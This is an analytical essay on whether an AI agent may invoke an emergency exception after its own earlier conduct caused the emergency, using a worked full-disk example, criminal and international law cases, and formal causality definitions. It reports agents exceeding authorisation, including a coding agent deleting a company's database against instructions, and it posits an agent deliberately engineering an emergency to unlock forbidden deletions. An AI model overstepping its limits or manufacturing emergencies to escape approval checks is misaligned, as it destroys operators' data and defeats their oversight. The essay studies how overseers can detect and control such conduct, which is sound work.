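# Attributing an Emergency to an AI Agent's Own Prior Actions

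## The rule against relying on an emergency one has caused

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools over many steps, such as editing files, running commands on a server or paying invoices. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that whoever deploys an agent decides how much it does between human checks. Operators, the people and firms that run agents, usually also require a person's approval for some actions and forbid others.

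An emergency exception lets an agent exceed its normal limits when waiting for approval would allow serious harm. The bar is the rule that an agent may not use this exception in a self-created emergency, which is one that its own earlier acts or omissions helped cause. Similarly, criminal law often denies people a defence based on a danger they caused, and international law does much the same to states.

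To enforce the rule, a person or a program has to link an emergency that may leave only minutes to act with conduct by the agent that may go back weeks.

### Why an operator would grant the exception

The argument for the exception is that agents can act quickly. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses Boris Tane's proposal to make agents the first responders to software outages and call a human only when the agent is stuck. Tane has started a company based on the idea. Hochstein notes that such an agent can repair things only if it has permission to act without a human. He expects some teams to allow this, and expects that an agent's attempted repair will one day make a bad incident worse before anyone steps in.

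Some products already let AI agents act with fewer restrictions in emergencies. According to Microsoft's *run modes* page for its SRE Agent, which looks after cloud services, incident response plans start in autonomous mode by default, so the agent acts without waiting for approval. This is broader than an emergency exception because it removes the approval step for the whole plan. *Break-Glass Access (Agent)*, an entry in the software vendor Prefactor's glossary, is closer to such an exception. It defines an emergency procedure that gives an agent extra permissions during a critical incident, with logging, an automatic time limit and a later review. The definition sets no condition about who caused the incident.

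*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a gatekeeper program checks an agent's authority before each change and only certified human operators can sign an emergency override. Agents never hold the override credentials. An operator who chooses this design doesn't need the rule, but has to wait for a human to sign each override.

*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that clearly shows the gap this rule is meant to fill. Its simulated townspeople, run by language models, may break traffic rules when a real emergency demands it. Before breaking one, an agent scores from 1 to 100 how well the situation justifies doing so, considering whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is the minimum needed, and whether a compliant action would achieve the same thing. If the score falls below the agent's personal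 threshold, the agent must comply. One agent with a threshold of 65 gave a score of 8 before a café fire, 91 when the fire was two tiles away, and 11 once it was out.

That score depends on current cues alone, so an agent that had lit the fire itself would presumably also get 91. Leaving out who started the fire does no harm in the experiment, where the experimenters start it, but it would matter a good deal for an agent that has spent three weeks changing settings on the server it is now trying to rescue.

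### How an agent comes to gain from its own trouble

Suppose an operator tells an agent to cut storage costs. Old backups are the biggest cost, but deleting them requires an approval that nobody gets around to giving. If an emergency exception lets the agent delete them without approval when the disk is full, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to let the disk fill.

More often, the agent probably causes the emergency without planning to, then finds that the exception permits actions that would otherwise be forbidden. Even then, the exception can make the agent less careful. If the operator scores the agent on finished tasks and counts emergency deletions as permitted, a run in which the agent let the disk fill up may score as well as one in which it monitored disk space.

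*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks, for 6,864 runs in all, with a forbidden action technically possible in each task. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of runs, and they did so even without an attacker. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a permitted route that takes more steps than a shortcut, compared with 17.6% when the material contained malicious instructions. But the runs stopped at about five minutes, and none of the fourteen kinds of pressure was an emergency exception, so the figures can't show whether agents would deliberately cause an emergency to gain such an exception.

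*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes case studies in which agents faced deadlocks with no compliant solution. Agents reinterpreted a hard constraint as a negotiable guideline when urgency cues were present, but refused and explained why when the same deadlock lacked those cues. An emergency exception would give an agent under that pressure an actual rule to cite for breaking the constraint.

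AI agents have created emergencies. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes a coding agent at the software firm PocketOS that hit a credential mismatch during routine work and, despite instructions against destructive commands, deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The agent used a single command, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

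### An invented example: the full disk

In an invented case, an agent runs a firm's database servers. It may not delete backups without approval unless data loss is imminent. Data already fills 700 GB of the 1,000 GB disk.

| Day | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 21 | The firm's data grows at its ordinary rate | Adds 105 GB |
| 1 | The agent turns on debug files, detailed records that help to trace faults | Adds 120 GB in all |
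| 9 | The agent postpones a 200 GB expansion of the disk | Capacity stays at 1,000 GB |
| 15 | The agent mutes a low-space warning | No change in space |
| 21 | A customer imports data | Adds 150 GB |

The total is 1,075 GB, 75 GB more than the disk can hold. On day 21 the agent has 12 minutes before the database stops. It deletes backups to make room and cites the emergency as its reason.

The agent's debug files took up disk space, and its postponement kept more space from becoming available. Muting the warning did not change how much space was free, so it matters only if somebody would have acted on the warning. The customer added more data than the debug files did, but knew nothing about the state of the disk.

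Removing the debug files would have brought the total down to 955 GB, which fits. If the agent could have done that within the 12 minutes, it didn't need to delete the backups. This objection doesn't depend on the bar, since it would apply equally if an engineer had turned the debug files on. A well-drafted exception already requires checking for such alternatives, and the bar adds the question of whether the agent caused the emergency.

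### On purpose, carelessly, or through reasonable work

The same three steps fit three quite different stories.

In one case, the agent has to meet a storage budget and aims to get rid of the backups. It fills the disk, delays the fix, silences the alarm and waits for an emergency.

In another, it turns on the debug files to diagnose a fault and forgets about them. It postpones the expansion without checking how much space is left, then mutes the warning because the warning keeps interrupting other work.

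In the last case, an engineer has asked for the debug files, and the expansion falls in a week when the firm allows no hardware changes. Nobody has told the agent about the import. Before postponing the expansion, it calculates that storage use will reach 925 GB on day 21 (700 + 105 + 120), leaving 75 GB free. It mutes a warning that repeats what it has already worked out.

The bar is easy to defend when the agent caused the emergency deliberately, because otherwise the exception would reward it for doing so. The bar is harder to defend when the agent was careless. Refusing the exception might encourage care, but some carelessness is trivial. When the agent acted reasonably, the bar looks like a mistake. An agent that has run a system for weeks will have done something that contributed to almost any failure of that system, so a bar that applied to any contribution, however small, would remove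 the exception for the agents most likely to need it. *Prior fault and contrived criminal defences*, by Jahangir, Child and Crombag, describes how criminal lawyers draw similar lines between dangers that a defendant intended, foresaw or merely ought to have foreseen.

A list of the agent's actions isn't enough to distinguish the three stories. An enforcer would also need to know what information the agent had on days 1, 9 and 15, and what it was trying to achieve. Instead of settling whether an agent has intentions in the human sense, the enforcer could ask the easier question of whether the agent would have acted differently if no exception had been available.

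### What an enforcer has to find out

Whoever applies the bar has four questions to answer:

1. What did the agent do before the emergency?
2. Would the emergency have happened anyway?
3. Was the agent's part large enough, and blameworthy enough, for the bar to apply?
4. Can the enforcer know all this in time?

An agent's action history is the full sequence of what it saw and did, across all its sessions, before the emergency. An enforcer never has this history and must rely on a log, the stored record, which may be incomplete or false. It may also have provenance, a record of who or what produced a file, setting or message, from what, and when. Good provenance would connect 120 GB of files on day 21 to a setting that the agent changed on day 1. The enforcer must also choose a look-back window, the period before the emergency in which it examines the agent's conduct, and this choice can decide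 the case. A seven-day window would include only the muted warning, while a fourteen-day window would add the postponed expansion but still miss the debug files.

Deciding whether the emergency would have happened anyway requires a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. A counterfactual needs a baseline, which is the alternative conduct with which the enforcer compares what the agent actually did. If the baseline is an agent that never turned on the debug files, the total is 955 GB, which fits on the disk. If it is an agent that left them on but let the expansion go ahead, the disk has a capacity of 1,200 GB, which is also enough. Each of the agent's two actions is therefore a cause under the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, though other tests exist. The warning is harder to assess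 because the answer depends on what a member of staff would have done about it between day 15 and day 21.

Tools for debugging agents could help here. A replay restores an earlier state, changes one thing and runs the agent forward again. Some of these tools look for the decisive step, the earliest single step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In the server case, that step is turning on the debug files, which may well be the agent's most innocent action.

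The contribution threshold is how large and how blameworthy the agent's part must be before the bar applies. A contribution's size can differ from how much blame it deserves. The debug files account for 120 of the 375 GB that arrived over the three weeks, about a third, but the agent may have had a good reason for them. The muted warning accounts for none of the 375 GB, yet a reviewer might blame the agent most for that.

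Enforcing the rule also takes time. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents an agent that took the word "continue" as permission to install software. The lead researcher noticed and stopped it after 12 minutes. A second agent, assigned to oversight, found and removed one unauthorised package about 18 hours after the episode began. Only a later forensic review found the 107 unauthorised directories and the corrupted registry of the agent's skills. The researcher could stop the agent without knowing any of this, but an enforcer of the rule has to know something about what the agent did earlier before it can refuse, and in the server case it has the same 12 minutes to find out.

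### Deciding before the act and reviewing it afterwards

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates an enforcement layer, which can stop an agent's action before it takes effect, from an audit layer, which people rely on when they contest the action later. The bar on relying on a self-caused emergency could apply at either layer, but it would be a different rule before the action than after it.

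A program or a person must decide whether to allow the deletion before it happens, while the disk is filling. Wrongly refusing may lose live data, and wrongly allowing it loses the backups. A defendant bears the consequences when a court denies a defence, but when an operator denies the exception to an agent, the firm and its customers lose the data, including customers who had no part in the agent's conduct. The argument for refusing anyway is that an agent that expects a refusal gains nothing by manufacturing an emergency. This is a good reason to refuse an agent that schemes deliberately, but a very weak reason to refuse one that did the calculations and didn't know about the import.

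A human approver may not help much if the screen doesn't show the agent's part in causing the emergency. *Authorization Architectures* recommends that approvers see the operation, its target and arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the scope of the agent's authority. That is far better than a bare request for permission, but approvers still wouldn't see who filled the disk unless someone added the agent's earlier conduct to the display.

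After the emergency, reviewers have days instead of minutes to compare logs, question staff and run replays. They cannot bring back the backups, and their finding will change what the agent does next time only if the operator acts on it, for example by withdrawing the exception from that agent, narrowing its permissions or retraining the model.

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an operator or control system refusing an agent an emergency exception because the agent had caused the emergency. This is weak evidence about what operators do in private. Wang and colleagues drew their 695 documented agent incidents from two public repositories of cases where a deployed AI system caused harm or controversy, and a successful refusal would normally cause neither. They also found that incident reports rarely give consistent details about approval requirements or what an agent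 was permitted to do, so an outsider often could not tell from a report whether the agent had an emergency exception.

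## What the law counts as contributing to an emergency

Courts have often refused an emergency defence to people and states that helped to cause the emergency, but they have differed widely on how much contribution rules out the defence. The same defendant could lose the defence in one American state and keep it in another, and tribunals disagreed about whether Argentina could plead an emergency over the same economic collapse. If an operator writes "an agent may not use the emergency exception if it contributed to the emergency", nobody can apply that rule until the operator specifies how much contribution counts.

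### A stalled truck in Vermont

In criminal law, the defence of necessity clears a person who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. The defendant lost this defence very easily in *State v. Squires* (Supreme Court of Vermont, 1986). Roger Squires went to a tavern in his truck with his seventeen-year-old nephew and drank until his blood alcohol level reached 0.24%. Because Squires was too drunk to drive, his nephew took the wheel, but he was unfamiliar with the truck and stalled it in the middle of a busy road while trying to back out of the parking lot. At his trial for driving under the influence, Squires argued that he had needed to take over.

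Vermont allows the defence only if the emergency arose through no fault of the defendant, and a defendant must offer some evidence of this before the jury may consider the defence. The court held that Squires couldn't offer any. His drinking had forced the nephew to drive, and the nephew's driving had led to the stall, so Squires had created the emergency himself.

The court called this fault, but it is hard to see what Squires did wrong. Drinking in a tavern is legal, and a drunk man who lets someone else drive is usually doing the right thing. The opinion is a few paragraphs long and does not find that Squires could have foreseen a truck stalled across the road. In practice the court required only a causal chain that began with something he did. DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, objects to a Mississippi decision on similar grounds. A man who had been drinking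 drove his sick girlfriend towards a hospital, and the judges suggested that a "without fault" condition would rule out the defence in such cases. DeGirolami replies that by "fault" they seem to have meant any contribution at all, since the drinking was not a crime and was unrelated to her illness.

An enforcer who followed *Squires* would refuse the exception to the server agent in every version of the full-disk story, because the agent turned on the debug files that filled the disk. It wouldn't matter that an engineer had asked for the files. This rule is easy to apply, because the enforcer needs to establish only the causal chain, but it also excludes people who seem to deserve the defence. DeGirolami cites an example from the drafters of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that several American states have followed: a man who speeds to get his pregnant wife to hospital would lose the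 defence because he helped cause the pregnancy.

### Grading the fault

According to DeGirolami's survey, American states differed on how much defendants could contribute to an emergency and still use the defence. Colorado allowed it only if the defendant's own conduct played no part in the emergency, while California required defendants to prove that they had not substantially contributed to it. The most common rule, which New York used, required the emergency to have arisen through no fault of the defendant. Arizona denied the defence to people who had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly put themselves in a situation where they would probably have to break the law. No state that had addressed the question expressly allowed the defence to someone who created the emergency on purpose.

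The Arizona rule suits AI agents better than most other rules do, because it focuses on how likely the emergency was when the agent acted. In the innocent version of the server story, the agent had calculated that the data would fit, so an emergency wasn't probable given what it knew.

Section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code limits the defence according to the defendant's fault in bringing about the emergency. A person who recklessly brought it about loses the defence to any offence for which recklessness is enough to convict, and the same rule applies to negligence. Recklessness means knowingly running a serious and unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed.

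*Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) gives the example of a camper van whose defective muffler throws off a spark and starts a forest fire. The fire threatens a town, and the driver burns a field to make a firebreak. If he was only negligent in starting the forest fire, the Code lets him keep the defence against a charge of intentional arson, but not against a charge of negligently burning property.

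Robinson objects that the section mentions recklessness and negligence but leaves out people who create the emergency on purpose, so on a literal reading an arsonist keeps a defence that a careless driver loses. DeGirolami avoids this result by reading the section as removing the defence whenever someone created the emergency with the same kind of fault that the offence requires.

The other gap is more troublesome. A rule that refers to "fault in causing the emergency" doesn't specify what the actor must have been negligent about. The driver might have been negligent about having a bad muffler, about the chance of a spark, about the chance that a spark would start a forest fire, or about the chance that the fire would threaten a town and force somebody to burn a field. Similarly, an agent could be careless in leaving debug files on the server for three weeks and still have no reason to expect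 that anyone would have to delete backups because of them.

An operator could borrow the Code's grading by writing separate rules against deliberate and careless loss of data. If the agent had forgotten the debug files, a reviewer could decide after the emergency that it lost the backups through carelessness, and tighten its permissions. If it had filled the disk on purpose, it would count as having destroyed the backups deliberately and might lose the exception permanently. Grading helps much less before the deletion, when the control system must either allow or block the command.

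### How substantial is substantial?

International law lets a state plead necessity as a defence for breaking an obligation, but not if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". This bar is in Article 25(2)(b) of the articles on state responsibility, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law. Article 25 also requires that breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed or of the international community.

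Those words set no minimum contribution, but the Commission added one in its commentary, which requires the contribution to be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". The articles have similar bars for two other defences, force majeure (an irresistible event that makes compliance impossible) and distress (a threat to lives in an official's care). The Commission said it worded the necessity bar more categorically to keep necessity within narrower limits.

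In its judgment on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dams, a joint project on the Danube that Hungary had abandoned, the International Court of Justice held that Hungary could not rely on necessity because it had helped to bring the situation about "by act or omission". If operators adopted the same wording, both the debug files and the server agent's postponement of the disk expansion would count as contributions to the emergency, even though the postponement added no data.

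Whether a contribution is "substantial" depends on what it is measured against. The debug files made up about a third of the data that arrived over the three weeks, but only 11% of the 1,075 GB that the disk would have had to hold. They also equaled 160% of the 75 GB shortfall, more than enough to account for the whole emergency. The customer's import and the firm's ordinary growth were each large enough to account for it too, at 200% and 140% of the shortfall. An enforcer could use accurate figures to call the agent's part either minor or overwhelming, so an operator who wants a size threshold has to specify the basis for comparison.

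The agent that wanted the backups gone and the agent that was following an engineer's request both added 120 GB and postponed 200 GB of new capacity, so even an agreed measure of the size of their contributions can't distinguish them. If the operator wants to treat them differently, the threshold has to include some element of fault.

### One crisis, several tribunals

Arbitrators had several chances to apply the rule to the same events after Argentina's economic crisis. In January 2002 the government adopted an emergency law, devalued the peso and converted dollar contracts into pesos. Foreign investors brought claims under investment treaties. Argentina pleaded necessity, and investors answered that its own policies had helped cause the crisis.

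In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal found that government policies had contributed significantly to the crisis and rejected Argentina's plea of necessity. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), another tribunal accepted the plea, partly because the investors had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis. The Vermont court, by contrast, expected Squires himself to show that he was free of fault. When the evidence about causes is mixed, as it usually is in an economic crisis, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof.

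The tribunal in the Enron case (2007) addressed causes more directly. Enron, which had invested in an Argentine gas transport company, and Argentina disagreed about whether domestic policy or outside shocks had caused the crisis. The tribunal concluded that both had played a part, and that the state had made a "substantial contribution". It said that no single administration had caused the problem, which had been "compounding its effects for a decade", but that the state as a whole had to answer for it.

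That reasoning would be awkward to apply to an AI agent. It implies a look-back window long enough to catch slow build-ups, and it treats successive governments as one actor. Operators often replace the language model inside an agent while keeping its name, tools and permissions. If they do this on day 10, the model that deletes the backups on day 21 never chose to turn on the debug files. Holding the agent responsible "as a whole" still makes sense as a way to make the operator careful, but less sense as a way to discourage the model from scheming.

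### The step that the Enron tribunal skipped

Argentina applied to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), under whose rules the parties had arbitrated, to have the Enron award annulled. In ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010), a three-member committee set aside the tribunal's ruling on necessity. An annulment committee doesn't retry the case and can annul only for serious defects, such as a failure to apply the governing law or to give reasons. The committee therefore examined how the tribunal had reached its answer and didn't decide whether Argentina had contributed to its crisis.

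The committee thought it obvious that "contributed" could have more than one meaning. On the most literal reading, the state loses the defence if its conduct had any causal link to the emergency, however small, even if it did nothing blameworthy and could not have foreseen the result.

The tribunal apparently did not mean this, because it described the bar as a way to stop a party from profiting from its own fault. It then needed to decide what counted as fault, but it did not choose any of the possibilities the committee listed: the state's intent to cause the emergency, recklessness, negligence, or some still lesser fault.

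Instead, the tribunal had relied on the economist Sebastián Edwards, whose expert report the investors had submitted. Edwards wrote that outside factors played a minor role compared with Argentina's "own misguided policies", which had greatly amplified the effects of external shocks. The tribunal accepted this and concluded that Argentina had contributed to the situation of necessity.

The committee held that the tribunal should have reasoned in three steps:

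1. Find the facts, using all the evidence, including the economist's report.
2. Decide what the legal test requires and apply it to those facts.
3. Conclude whether the state "contributed" in the legal sense.

The tribunal had gone straight from the facts to its conclusion. In the committee's view, it had applied an economist's opinion instead of the law, which was a ground for annulment. The parties had apparently never argued about the meaning of "contributed", but the committee held that the tribunal still had to apply the right test.

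An economist who says that a misguided policy made a crisis worse has not necessarily established fault. A policy can be misguided by the standards of economics, especially with hindsight, without being negligent. When the committee discussed whether Argentina had other ways to deal with the crisis, it asked whether a tribunal should use everything it knows at the date of the award or only what a reasonable decision-maker could have known at the time. The same choice arises over the agent's decision to postpone the disk expansion, which is clearly a mistake by day 21 but may have been sensible on day 9, when the agent's own forecast showed 75 GB to spare.

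Operators could easily repeat the tribunal's error. Suppose a diagnostic tool reports that the debug files filled the disk, and the control system withdraws the exception as soon as the tool identifies one of the agent's actions as a cause. The tool has found a cause, as the economist did, but nobody has taken the second step of judging whether the agent contributed too much. Even a perfect tool wouldn't fix this, because the operator has to decide how much contribution is too much.

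The case also shows why the bar should appear in the text of the exception. The treaty had its own clause for measures necessary to protect essential security interests. The Enron tribunal read the conditions of Article 25 into that clause, so Argentina lost both defences on the same reasoning. The committee reviewing the *CMS* award had considered the two sets of conditions different. An operator who grants an emergency exception in one document and states a general rule against self-created emergencies in another invites the same argument over whether the rule limits the exception.

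### The thresholds applied to the full disk

The table applies five possible thresholds to the three versions of the server story. It assumes that the agent's part counts as substantial.

| Threshold | Agent filled the disk on purpose | Agent forgot the files and didn't check the space | Agent did the calculation and didn't know of the import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any causal link | Barred | Barred | Barred |
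| Substantial contribution, with or without fault | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Negligence or worse | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Recklessness or worse | Barred | Depends on whether it noticed the risk | Allowed |
| Intention | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |

The thresholds near the top are easy to prove but unfair to innocent agents, while the lower ones seem fairer but require evidence that is harder to find.

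Negligence may be the most practical of the fault-based tests. The enforcer only has to establish what a careful agent would have done with the same information, not what the agent was thinking. For example, a careful agent would surely check the free space before postponing a disk expansion. But the operator has to set that standard in advance, preferably in writing, or reviewers will set it with hindsight.

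Recklessness depends on whether the agent actually noticed the danger, so the muted warning matters. If the log shows that the agent read a message about low space on day 15 and silenced it as a distraction, that is good evidence that it knew of the risk, though not conclusive, because the agent may have taken the message for a false alarm.

To prove intention, an enforcer would need evidence that the agent wanted the emergency or the exception that came with it. A written plan would be enough, and so might a pattern of behaviour that makes sense only if the agent wanted the exception, although a single disk filling up will rarely show such a pattern.

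### Refusing the exception or punishing the earlier conduct

Robinson thinks refusing the defence is the wrong remedy when a person caused the emergency himself. Suppose a man starts a forest fire so that he will have an excuse to burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Once the fire threatens a town, everybody should want the farm to burn, whoever lit the fire. If the law denies the man a defence, he has less reason to save the town, and the farm's owner could lawfully stop him. He would also be committing a crime by burning the field, while a neighbour who helped him would not.

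Robinson would let the man burn the farm as a firebreak, then convict him for starting the original fire in order to get the farm burned. If the man had only known that his conduct might make a firebreak necessary, he would be guilty of recklessly destroying the farm. He would still have a strong reason to set the firebreak, because he might have to answer for the deaths and damage if the town burned.

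On this view, the server agent may delete the backups if that is the only way to save the live data, and the enforcer afterwards examines what the agent did on days 1, 9 and 15. The enforcer would have to prove that this earlier conduct caused the emergency, and that on those days the agent intended somebody to delete the backups, or knew or should have known that this might happen.

Robinson admits this is difficult, because juries usually infer intent from what people were doing at the time, and here the revealing act comes long before the harm. Turning on debug files looks the same whether an agent wants to find a fault or fill a disk. He considers helping prosecutors with a presumption that the defendant could rebut, but thinks American constitutional law may forbid it. An operator wouldn't face that obstacle when setting rules for its own agents.

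Another advantage of Robinson's rule is that it covers an agent that creates the need for an act but leaves someone else to perform it. The bar only stops an agent from using the exception itself, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that filled the disk so that an engineer, or a second agent, would delete the backups.

Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, reaches a similar result and argues that there isn't much of a puzzle if each act is judged at its own time. In his example, Alice wants to flood Ben's farm. She blows up a dam while standing next to a valve that can divert the water. The water will destroy a town if she does nothing, so she turns the valve and floods the farm, as she had planned. In Alexander's view, she was wrong to blow up the dam, but turning the valve was right and arguably her duty.

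Alexander disagrees with Robinson about what makes the earlier act culpable. For Alexander, culpability depends on the risks the person believed they were taking and their reasons for taking them, not on the outcome. An epileptic who knowingly drives without his medication has already done wrong, whether or not he has a seizure. In the server case, an enforcer could therefore act against an agent that fills a disk to get rid of the backups, even if an engineer adds space on day 20 and no emergency occurs. The enforcer would have to prove what the agent believed on day 1, but not that the debug files caused the disk to fill.

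The same test is lenient towards carelessness. An agent that never thought about disk space didn't believe it was running a risk, so on Alexander's account it seems to have done nothing culpable. Many operators would object to that, since they want agents to check for such risks.

DeGirolami defends the bar, within limits. He argues that a justified act is one that was not wrongful and deserves no punishment, and that we can't judge whether an act was justified without considering how the person got into the situation. In his main example, Joe, who may have stabbed his girlfriend Jane, drives her to hospital while drunk. A drunk friend who arrived after the stabbing and drove her there would have a better claim to the defence than Joe, even though both would be doing the same thing for the same reason. DeGirolami uses this comparison to answer Robinson's example of the neighbour at the firebreak.

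DeGirolami would presume that Joe has no defence if he purposely, knowingly or recklessly committed the crime that directly caused the emergency. Negligence would not trigger the presumption. Joe could rebut it with some evidence that he had not been that culpable, that his crime had not directly caused the emergency, or that the harm he prevented clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he did. The prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the drive was not justified.

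An enforcer using this version would have less to prove about the agent's foresight. DeGirolami looks for fault in the earlier conduct itself, so it is enough that Joe meant to stab Jane, whether or not he expected to drive drunk afterwards. But the earlier conduct must also be a crime. The nearest equivalent for an agent is breaking the operator's rules, and it isn't clear that this happened in the server story. Even the careless agent broke no rule before day 21 unless the operator had forbidden agents to postpone expansions without checking the space, or to mute capacity warnings.

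His argument is also somewhat weaker when the defendant is an AI agent. It rests on what a wrongdoer deserves, and it is doubtful whether an agent deserves anything in that sense. Refusing the exception would mainly hurt the firm and its customers. The part of his proposal that applies best to agents is the allowance for cases where an act prevents much more harm than it causes. Under it, even an agent that recklessly filled the disk could delete old backups to save the only copy of the live data.

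Robinson and Alexander seem to be right about most emergencies, since the people who need the database have usually done nothing wrong. But their solution depends on someone responding to the earlier conduct afterwards, as a court can by imprisoning the arsonist. If an operator allows the deletion and never reviews the earlier conduct, or reviews it without changing the agent's permissions or training, a scheming agent has achieved its goal. The case for refusing immediately is therefore strongest where the evidence of intention is already clear and the operator has no reliable way to respond later.

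Robinson notes that another criminal lawyer, George Fletcher, would allow the defence but make the person who caused the emergency compensate the victims. In Article 27, the International Law Commission similarly left open whether a state whose plea of necessity succeeds must make good the losses it caused. Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded. An AI agent can't pay anyone, so the cost would fall on the operator, who also decides how closely to supervise the agent and how much damage it can do.

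## Defining cause when several things led to the emergency

To apply any threshold in the law, from any causal link up to intention, the enforcer must be able to tell whether the agent's conduct caused the emergency. Different definitions of "cause" give different answers in the full-disk case.

### Undoing one thing at a time

The table shows the results of the but-for test for the original 150 GB import and for a 300 GB import. Each entry gives the total data and the disk size in gigabytes. The firm's own data comes to 805 GB by day 21, and the debug files come to 120 GB.

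| What the enforcer undoes | Import of 150 GB | Import of 300 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,075 on 1,000: full | 1,225 on 1,000: full |
| The debug files | 955 on 1,000: fits | 1,105 on 1,000: full |
| The postponement | 1,075 on 1,200: fits | 1,225 on 1,200: full |
| Both of the agent's acts | 955 on 1,200: fits | 1,105 on 1,200: fits |
| The import | 925 on 1,000: fits | 925 on 1,000: fits |

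The debug files, the postponement and the import all pass the test when the import is the smaller one. When it is the larger one, undoing either of the agent's acts alone would not prevent the emergency, but undoing both would. The import still passes, so an enforcer who tests one event at a time would blame the customer and clear the agent.

The agent even benefits under this test from having taken both actions. If it had turned on the debug files but let the expansion go ahead, the total would be 1,225 GB on a 1,200 GB disk. The files would then be a but-for cause, because the other 1,105 GB would have fitted without them. If it had postponed the expansion but never turned on the files, the postponement would be a but-for cause. Either action therefore counts as a cause if the agent takes it alone, but neither counts if it takes both. This is a case of overdetermination, in which more causes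 are present than the outcome needs.

### Two definitions built on equations

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with overdetermination by describing a situation as a set of variables linked by equations. For the larger import, let D = 1 if the agent turned on the debug files, H = 1 if it held back the expansion, and C = 1 if the customer imported the data. The disk is full (F = 1) when

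805 + 120D + 300C > 1,200 − 200H

In the actual case D, H and C all equal 1, and 1,225 is more than 1,000.

Their definition lets the enforcer run the but-for test under a contingency, meaning a setting of the other variables that may differ from what happened. An event is a cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some contingency, the outcome disappears without the event and still occurs with it.
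3. No part of the event is superfluous. Otherwise "turning on the debug files and sending a status report" would count as a cause.

For the debug files, the useful contingency is one where the expansion went ahead. Writing [D ← 0, H ← 0] for "set both variables to 0 and work out the rest":

- [D ← 0, H ← 0] gives F = 0, because 1,105 GB fits on 1,200 GB.
- [D ← 1, H ← 0] gives F = 1, because 1,225 GB does not.

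So the debug files are a cause. The postponement is also a cause, under the contingency that the agent never turned on the files, because 1,105 GB fits on the expanded disk but not on the original one. The full version of the second condition is stricter: the outcome must also occur when only part of the contingency is applied, or when intermediate variables are reset to their actual values.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows fewer contingencies. The enforcer may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. In the server case, if the enforcer removes the debug files, the expansion stays postponed and the disk still fills. The disk also fills if the expansion goes ahead but the debug files remain. Only changing both prevents the disk from filling (F = 0), so the pair is a cause and each act is only "part of a cause".

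One of Halpern's examples is very close to the server case. Company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50 kg, each company is a cause under the 2005 definition, but only the two together are a cause under the modified one. If it takes 80 kg, A is a cause under every version of the definition. B is not a cause under the modified definition, and is a cause under the 2005 definition only if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kg instead. Halpern admits that the right answer isn't clear.

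Under the NESS test, which lawyers use for such cases, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The debug files qualify because, together with the import and the firm's own data, they would overfill even the expanded disk, while the import and the data alone would not. The postponement qualifies through a different set, which consists of the firm's data, the import and the smaller disk. Du and Chen (2026) propose *Audita*, an auditing system for groups of AI agents and robots. They prove that their test, which uses Halpern's modified definition, gives the same results as NESS in the kinds of incident they study.

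An operator who writes "caused" into the bar should therefore add "or was part of a cause". Otherwise an agent could argue, correctly under the modified definition, that nothing it did was a cause by itself.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under these definitions, an event either is a cause or isn't. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) extends Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition, which treats the server case the same way as the 2005 one, by scoring an event's degree of responsibility. A cause scores 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. An event that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter scores 1, because one changed vote would reverse the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each supporter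 scores 1/6.

With the 300 GB import, the enforcer has to change one thing before either of the agent's acts matters, so k = 1 and each act scores 1/2, while the import scores 1. With the 150 GB import, both acts and the import score 1.

Researchers disagree about whether the score still applies under Halpern's modified definition. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents, argues that it doesn't, because k counts variables moved away from their actual values and the modified definition moves none. Du and Chen instead divide 1 by the number of events in the cause plus the number held fixed, which again gives 1/2 for each of the agent's acts.

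The scores for the debug files, the postponement and the import add up to 2, so a score of 1/2 doesn't mean half the fault. Chockler and Halpern also point out that American tort law often rejects the idea behind the score, since one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another also caused the injury. And if an operator barred only agents scoring above 1/2, an agent with three acts, any one of which was enough given everything else, would not be barred, because each act would score 1/3.

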